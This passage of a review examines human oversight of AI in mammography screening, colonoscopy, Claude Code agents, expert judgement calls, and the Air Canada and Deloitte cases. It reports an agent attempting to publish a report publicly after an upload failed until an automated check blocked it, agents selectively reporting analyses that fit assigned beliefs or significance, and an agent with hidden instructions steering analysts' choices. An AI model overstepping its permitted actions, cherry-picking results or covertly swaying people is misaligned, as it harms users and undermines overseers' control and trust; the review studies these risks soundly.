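A second reading is worthwhile only if the first radiologist is reasonably likely to have missed something. Such misses are rare in the lowest group, where a second radiologist might read for well over 100 hours to find one more cancer.

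A score below 10 did not rule out cancer, though. In earlier studies of the same software version, 87–90% of cancers found at screening had scored 10, but only 45% of those found between screenings had. So more than half of the cancers that screening had missed were in the range where MASAI used a single reader. Only a trial with follow-up could show whether dropping the second reading for those scores would do harm.

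The designers could also halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate among the first 80,000 women was as low as 3 per 1,000, compared with the usual 5. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the control group.

An individual radiologist could not have set the threshold this well. The trial needed about 100,000 women to test for a 20% increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would take 20 years to see that many, and would also need a comparison group. Daily experience is also one-sided, because a radiologist soon learns whether a woman they recalled had cancer but may wait two years to learn about one they cleared.

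Radiologists still used their own judgement on each case. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the software flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the group's 1,110.

Lång and colleagues also hoped the score would influence the radiologists, making them slower to recall healthy women when it was low and slower to dismiss a faint sign of cancer when it was high. Other programmes try to prevent that influence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read every examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send a case to a joint meeting even if neither had flagged it. This keeps their readings independent of the AI but doesn't reduce the number of readings. MASAI tested its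 whole procedure at once, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the score, the marks or the second reading.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

A tool that radiologists have come to trust can badly mislead them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were deliberately wrong.

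| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the experiment compares these ratings with ones made after correct suggestions, not with unaided ratings, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping readers. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the test set, which Sánchez notes is far more often than for systems in clinical use. No patient's treatment depended on the answers.

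Later studies mostly agree, though they are small. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans normal without AI and 23% when the AI marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 63% normal both times, so experience protected them better than in Dratsch's experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had rated a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases, errors that their ratings alone would not have revealed.

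The most worrying result for MASAI concerns cancers that an AI fails to mark. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. A low AI score in MASAI could reassure a radiologist in the same way, and there would be no second reader to catch the missed cancer.

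Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false alarms had not increased. But false alarms reflect only the errors that come from believing a high score. Errors from believing a low score would show up as cancers found between screenings, and the final results make a large effect of that kind unlikely. The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because radiologists may follow wrong advice quite often and still do better overall with a tool that is seldom wrong, particularly if the programme has two radiologists read the riskiest cases.

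Telling doctors about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez also reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which wrong suggestions from a chatbot made doctors' reasoning less accurate, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Dratsch's suggestions in Medical Xpress (2023) include showing the probability of each output and making sure users feel accountable for their decisions.

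### Whether doctors keep the skill to check

A radiologist can catch the software's mistakes only if they can still read a mammogram without it. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures beforehand and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

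This fall of about a fifth remained after statistical adjustment. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and Sánchez lists other possible causes, including seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients. A 2026 letter, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also urges caution about the finding.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

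| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors' raw rate was higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure.

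The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have come to depend on it. A modest loss of skill among doctors who do depend on AI would fit both results. Trainees may even gain from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, though it covered only six doctors.

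None of these studies concerns mammography. MASAI's instruction to look at the images before switching on the AI's marks may help radiologists keep their skills, but the trial didn't test that.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly measure how well their doctors work without AI. This is sensible for a department but hardly possible for a single doctor. A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided procedures before and 800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in three months, so one doctor would need nearly five years to perform 800.

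### What to monitor after the trial

MASAI's results apply to one version of one product, used with one make of mammography machine by mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. If any of these changes, a score of 10 may no longer mean the same thing. Even among the Swedish women in the trial, 7.2% scored 10, when the scale was meant to give that score to 10%. A larger shift, for example after a software update, could leave many women without a second reading even though nobody had decided to withdraw it.

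Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare and emerge too slowly to give an early warning. A programme that screens 25,000 women a year would expect about 44 at the control group's rate. A 20% increase would make that 53, but the yearly count can easily vary by six or seven through chance alone, and it isn't complete for at least two years. Programmes therefore also need to track figures available sooner, such as the share of women at each score, the recall rate and the number of cancers found at screening.

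For software updates, Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms and run new versions on them, using the known outcomes as a reference. This would show whether a new version gives lower scores to the cancers in those mammograms. It wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the new scores, or how the software performs on images from a new machine. Each version should also be compared with the original standard, because if every update may miss 20% more cancers than the one before, three updates could lead to 73% more missed cancers.

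A sepsis warning system shows how a bad tool can go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently, according to Sánchez. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so none of them could work out these rates.

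Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that suppliers make three promises that a hospital can test:

| Promise | What it means | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Outcomes match the tool's stated probabilities, so that about 90% of its "90% likely" cases turn out as predicted | Predictions compared with outcomes |
| Scope and equity | The tool has a stated purpose and works consistently for the groups it is meant for | The same figures by age, sex, ethnicity and type of illness |
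| Shift and uncertainty | The tool becomes less confident with unfamiliar data and passes doubtful cases to a person | Measures of uncertainty and the share of cases it declines |

The supplier produces the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. If the figures become materially worse than they were at deployment, the hospital investigates, has the tool recalibrated or retrained, or suspends it. Kelly calls this arrangement a contract but means a professional commitment, which doesn't settle who is legally liable.

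MASAI would meet only part of this standard. The benefit held across age groups and levels of breast density, but the trial didn't record ethnicity, so its results can't test that part of the second promise. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* offers a better model for testing across sites, because it checked an AI system's performance separately in five screening services and found that it held up in all five.

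Kelly's proposal also has gaps. It leaves each hospital to decide what counts as "materially" worse, and its list of triggers omits new equipment. More importantly, its figures describe the model alone, whereas MASAI's results came from radiologists working with the software. A tool's performance could satisfy all three promises while the people using it became less careful, so a screening programme would also have to measure how well they perform together.

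Suspending the tool is also difficult. Going back to double reading would raise the number of readings by 79%, and a programme that had employed fewer radiologists because of the tool would have too few to do the extra readings.

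## Professionals supervising coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents have mostly had to decide for themselves, one action at a time, how far to rely on them, whereas radiologists in the Swedish screening programme followed rules set in advance. An agent plans and carries out a series of steps with tools, so it can change files and run commands as well as write text. Much of the best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic has records of millions of interactions, but it is reporting on a product it sells, and outsiders can't inspect most of the data.

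### Approving one action at a time

A permission prompt pauses an agent until the user allows or refuses its next action. A programmer who asks Claude Code to fix a fault in an online shop might have to approve a change to a file, a command that runs the program, and another that deletes temporary files. Claude Code originally showed a prompt before every such step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

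In March 2026, Anthropic's figures showed users approving 93% of these prompts, which Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* took as a sign that the human check wasn't working. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure alone shows whether users are reviewing carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches them all can still approve 99.9% of prompts, and one who never looks approves 100%. Telling careful users from careless ones requires planting a dangerous command and checking who stops it.

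Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace most prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

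| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The software check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Most of the commands the testers noticed were also caught by the software.

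The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the lower rate, reading a prompt may not be worth the time. Suppose reading one takes five seconds, or about 8 cents of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, and one command in 1,000 would do $1,000 of damage. Early in the session, reading a prompt prevents 17 cents of damage on average. After 50 prompts it prevents 5 cents, which is less than the 8 cents it costs.

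Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, though, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Programmers protecting their own work might do better.

Anthropic's announcement also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment. Without one, the 89% means little, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions included a block, but it isn't clear how many of those blocks were justified.

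Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm and, more importantly, the sessions weren't randomly assigned to one method or the other. People may keep manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

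Even with these gaps, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is hard to dismiss. Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people review a few important actions better than hundreds of routine ones.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. This is some evidence that they review plans more closely, but many of the rejections may concern their preferences and have nothing to do with safety. A plan also can't cover what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish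 the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it, but someone who had only approved a plan to upload the report would have had no warning.

### Complacency or better-aimed supervision

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports both trends, where a turn is the stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops:

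| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions run without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic reads the two rows together as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The first row alone looks like complacency, as if people stopped looking after hundreds of sessions without a disaster, much as the testers did after 50 prompts.

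The reasons for interrupting partly support this reading. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But users made another 17% of interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions.

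Some of the rise in interruptions may simply be refusals that used to happen at the prompt, since a user who no longer gets prompts has to interrupt to refuse anything. The two columns also cover partly different people. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool, or had a bad accident with it, had probably stopped using it well before then.

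Watching an agent and interrupting it works well enough when its mistakes can be undone. If the agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, the programmer can stop it and restore the old version. If it deletes the only copy of a customer database, interrupting a few seconds later is useless. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API, the service through which other companies build on its models, were irreversible. So for most work, experienced users have probably replaced a check that caught little with one that suits them better. For the rare irreversible action, neither method offers much protection, and limiting what the agent can do would be safer.

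People also supervise individual steps less closely on hard tasks. On the API, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This is partly unavoidable, since a complex task has too many steps to approve separately. In Claude Code, the agent makes up for some of this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are useful, but they aren't verification, because an agent won't ask when it is confident in a wrong answer.

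### A trial of experts' judgement calls

Much of an expert's work consists of choices with more than one reasonable answer, unlike the question of whether a command is safe to run. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these choices themselves when they hand the rest of a job to an agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who were all affiliated with Anthropic, tested that assumption in a randomised trial in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

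Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate what an advisory programme had done for the farms and recommend whether to expand it or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions this involved, each with two defensible options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
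|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Expand the programme | End it |

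In Cornelißen's (2026) study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Coin flips determined which option the agent favoured, so people who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time, whatever their own preferences. That means participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it.

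In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore influence the conclusion through the earlier decisions, without arguing for it.

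A reader of the analysts' reports would have seen little trace of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most remembered their decisions accurately, so forgetfulness doesn't explain these answers. Experts behaved similarly before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which altered asking prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the estate agents largely denied it.

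The trial used only one task, one model and synthetic data. The researchers told the agent to take a side, which probably made it more persuasive than usual, and they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. Experts working in their own field might well follow an agent less than 86% of the time.

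But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral. In testing, one chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, the agent's preferences would therefore lead most analysts towards the same choices. If forty out of fifty analysts working independently recommend expanding the programme, their agreement is good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one person's choices. But if all fifty follow the same agent, their agreement may reflect little more than the agent's choices.

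### When there is no error to catch

Measuring overreliance, as the advice experiments did, requires knowing which answers are right. Herdağdelen and colleagues chose decisions for which nobody could know the right answer, so the 86% rate of following the agent can't show how much overreliance there was, if any.

Suppose the advisory programme raises the harvest per hectare by 10% but raises operating costs per hectare by 15%. Yield per dollar spent then falls by about 4%, since 1.10 ÷ 1.15 is about 0.96. An analyst who measures yield per hectare will probably recommend expanding the programme, while one who measures it per dollar will probably recommend ending it.

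Checking the analysis doesn't settle the matter, because the data and arithmetic are correct in both versions. The agent's record doesn't help either. The analyst could learn from it how often the agent miscalculates a yield, but there is no error rate for choosing one defensible measure over another.

The analyst can find out how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run them all with little effort. If 15 of the 16 support expanding the programme, it hardly matters that the analyst let the agent choose among them. If they split evenly, the conclusion depends on judgement, and the analyst should say so. In the example, the question is whether the farmers are short of land or money, and the cooperative can answer that better than the analyst or the agent.

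This works only if the analyst sees all 16 results. An agent that runs every version but reports only one can do more harm than an agent that runs a single version, because it can choose the result it favours. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and after trying several analyses they tended to select ones that fitted their assigned beliefs. Human researchers with different views on immigration have shown the same pattern.

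Agents can also favor certain results without being told to. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents repeated the economists Card and Krueger's well-known study of the minimum wage and employment. They could measure employment in several reasonable ways, such as counting heads or counting full-time equivalents. They chose a given measure between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most statistically significant result. Each measure is defensible, but choosing one because of its result makes chance findings look solid. Here the analyst can verify whether the agent settled on the measure before or after it saw the results.

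Accountability can also help, because a person who has to defend a choice has a reason to think about it. But the trial suggests that people can defend a choice fluently with arguments they took from the agent. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of software development, points out that a record of approvals doesn't show whether anyone considered the alternatives independently. It proposes that people record the alternatives and their reasons before accepting an agent's recommendation.

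Whether people take a position before the agent does probably matters more than whether they keep a record. In 77% of the trial's decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, so a record written afterwards might repeat the agent's case. Cornelißen recommends that people note which way they lean before they write the prompt. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the expert's view first, or make the best case for each option. The trial didn't test any of these ideas, and earlier experiments on making people think first gave mixed results.

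### How people check AI-written code

Code ought to be easier to check than a judgement call, because it can be plainly wrong and anyone can run it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), 527 researchers who write code, most at American universities, each described one occasion when they used an AI tool and how they decided whether its output was acceptable. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code. Other common checks were looking at the output, reading the code and inspecting a graph. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person.

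Running a program shows whether it crashes, but many serious errors don't cause a crash. Suppose a script combines a list of farms with a list of harvests and silently drops every farm whose name is spelled differently in the two files. It runs normally and draws a plausible graph, but the average harvest is wrong. To catch this, the programmer could invent data for three farms, one with a misspelled name, work out the correct average by hand, and write an automated test that compares the script's result with it. The programmer can then repeat the test after every change the agent makes. Researchers need such tests more than most programmers do, since they often write code to find out something they don't know and may not recognise a wrong answer.

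The figures may understate how careful researchers are. People described a single occasion from memory and may not have mentioned everything they did. O'Brien and colleagues counted phrases like "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a set of automated tests. The survey also dates from July and August 2025, when agents that run and correct their own code were less capable, so current practice may differ.

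The findings on confidence are harder to dismiss. People's confidence in their evaluation of the code was not reliably associated with the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it. A researcher who feels sure the code is right may therefore have checked it no more thoroughly than one who has doubts.

O'Brien and colleagues found that experience didn't make much difference to the checks either. Less experienced programmers had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, and experienced ones had more confidence in themselves, but both groups reported much the same checks. It may still be good advice to vary the checks with experience. Eric Ma, who builds statistical models with coding agents, calls trust "a dial you set with your ability to verify". On this view, experts can trust an agent more because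 they know what a good result looks like, while beginners have to check everything.

Professional software teams have a more formal check. A programmer usually submits a finished set of changes, called a pull request, for a colleague to review before it becomes part of the product. Some teams now have agents submit pull requests too. At Adobe, agents build and verify pricing pages, and engineers review the finished pull requests. At the robotics company Nuro, research agents work overnight and hand over pull requests in the morning. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than it did under the old default, so people will have to do more of their checking when they review the pull request.

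Someone who reviews a finished change instead of answering prompts sees how the pieces fit together, can run tests and has fewer decisions to make. But the review comes too late to prevent anything the agent did along the way. These customer accounts also don't show how many errors the reviewers catch. A team could measure this with the method Anthropic used on its testers, by planting known faults in a sample of pull requests and counting how many its reviewers notice.

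An organisation can also test an agent on the kind of work the organisation does. *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes one such attempt by Nesta, a British innovation charity that wanted to know how reliably agents set the direction of research as well as write code. A benchmark can score code against known answers, but there may be several good directions for research, so a score for that would partly measure how often the agent agrees with whoever wrote the benchmark.

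## Air Canada's chatbot and who answers for an AI's mistakes

Some AI mistakes will reach customers or clients however carefully an organisation reviews the output, and someone must bear the loss. The best-known ruling on who should bear it concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website and a refund of less than C$900.

### What the chatbot told the passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the chatbot answered that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, under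 which the airline accepts no requests after the trip.

Moffatt booked a flight there for C$794.98 and one back for C$845.38, and learned by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November. After months of emails, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page, and the airline didn't pay the refund.

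### Why the airline lost

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided this one from written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Rivers, the tribunal member in charge, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because Moffatt was its customer.
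2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
3. The airline was negligent. Rivers found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers summarized this argument as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

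The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't, and shouldn't have to check one against the other. Courts, by contrast, sanction lawyers who fail to check what a chatbot gives them. As a third defence, the airline relied on the terms of its contract, but it didn't submit a copy of them.

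Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The damages should have been C$670.88, because two totals in the decision are each wrong by C$10.

Lawyers largely agree about the result, but they don't treat it as a landmark in legal reasoning. Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The negligence finding is the weakest part, since Rivers had no evidence of how the chatbot worked or how the airline had tested it. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before ChatGPT was released, so it was probably an older kind of system. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, so a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar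 case.

### Accountability in five parts

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In public debate, people often use the word for only one of these elements, usually the consequences.

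In *Moffatt*, the actor was Air Canada and the forum was the tribunal, whose orders a court can enforce. If the airline's argument had succeeded, the actor would have been the chatbot, and no forum could have imposed consequences on it because it has no money or anything else to lose.

The explanation was the weakest element. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was or why it had given the wrong rule. A forum can draw conclusions from such silence. On a different point, when the airline offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare was, Rivers assumed that the evidence would have hurt its case. That was enough to compensate Moffatt, but nobody outside the airline learned whether other passengers had received the same answer.

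Rivers published the judgement with reasons. The consequence was small and might not be enough to make a company check its chatbot. Suppose 100 passengers had received the same answer and lost C$650 each, but only one had gone to the tribunal. The airline would have paid C$812 for C$65,000 of losses. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, L is far smaller for the airline than for its passengers as a group, although bad publicity may have cost it more than the award.

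### Deloitte's partial refund

A firm can also be accountable to a client under a contract. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited two books and an article that don't exist and gave the wrong title for another article. Paoli (2025) reported that it also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

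An academic who studies welfare, not the client, discovered the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August. The department asked Deloitte for an explanation the same day, according to correspondence it later released (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

Deloitte gave its fullest account on 2 September, in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). The employment department had approved one AI tool, for analysing computer code. Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". A language model asked to complete a citation may invent the missing part. All the staff had received training that covered checking output against its sources, and their review had corrected some errors but not all.

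Deloitte had written that it told the department about the nature and cause of the errors, but the department replied that Deloitte had "at no point" told it the cause was generative AI. The department asked Deloitte to correct the record and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of the contract's value.

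Deloitte's explanation also changed. In its September letter, the firm wrote that its review had followed its training and policies but missed some errors. In October, its chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second gives the client a better reason to ask for a refund. A forum that can keep asking questions may get a more candid answer than one that decides a case on a single round of submissions.

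The department still had to rely largely on Deloitte's word that the errors didn't affect its findings or recommendations. Deloitte based this claim on what it called an independent review, conducted under its own chief risk officer. An outside audit would have been better evidence. The jobseekers whose payments depend on the system had no part in the exchange.

### Who controls what

Three parties can influence whether an AI tool's mistake does harm. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it to use, and the user acts on what it produces.

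| Party | What it controls | In *Moffatt* | In the Deloitte case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and updates | Not named in the decision | OpenAI, whose models the tools used |
| Deployer | The tool's purpose, its source documents and the checks before release | Air Canada | Deloitte |
| User | What to ask and whether to act on the answer | Moffatt | Deloitte's staff |

In both cases the deployer paid. A deployer can try to recover the money from the developer, but whether it succeeds depends on the contract between them. The customer or client usually has no contract with the developer and may not know who the developer is.

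Deployers often try to shift some responsibility to users with a notice that the AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues think such notices give limited legal protection, and cite *Moffatt* as an example. The case supports them only indirectly, because the decision mentions no disclaimer. But its reasoning suggests that a general notice may not help much, since Air Canada lost even though it had published the correct rule itself, one click away. Blanchard and colleagues contrast notices with measures, available only to the deployer or developer, that improve the answer before the user sees it, such as making the system draw on vetted documents or having a person review its output.

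### What the EU's product liability rules change

Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, a person claiming compensation has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

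The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly classes software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes software people use over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

Several provisions deal with problems that are typical of AI:

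- **Updates.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates.
- **Changes by a deployer.** A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. So does one that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the maker.
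- **Several companies.** If a defective AI model makes a larger product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from the maker of either one. The companies then settle the shares between themselves.
- **Evidence.** Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.
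- **Disclaimers.** A contract can't exclude or limit liability to the injured person.

The evidence rule strengthens accountability where it was weakest in *Moffatt*, because an airline that told a court nothing about its defective product would risk losing for that reason alone.

But Moffatt couldn't have used these rules, which cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of private data. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* points out that they don't cover purely financial loss and that companies can't sue under them. The examples below assume that the software was defective and caused the harm.

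| What happens | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A medical AI tool causes a patient's injury | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, for financial losses such as the cost of recovery |
| An agent deletes a firm's customer database | No, the data is for professional use |
| A chatbot gives a passenger the wrong refund rule | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A consultant's AI tool invents references for a government client | No, the client isn't an individual and the loss is financial |

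The office manager's missed deadline would fall outside the rules for the same reasons as the last example. All these people and organisations would have to rely on contract or ordinary negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

Harmful advice is a harder case. Bloomberg Law's examples of covered harm include a chatbot that induces a user to self-harm, but the preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide these cases, because a company could argue that its chatbot's answer is information of that kind, while the injured person would reply that the defect is in the system that produced it.

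### Which countries have the rules in place

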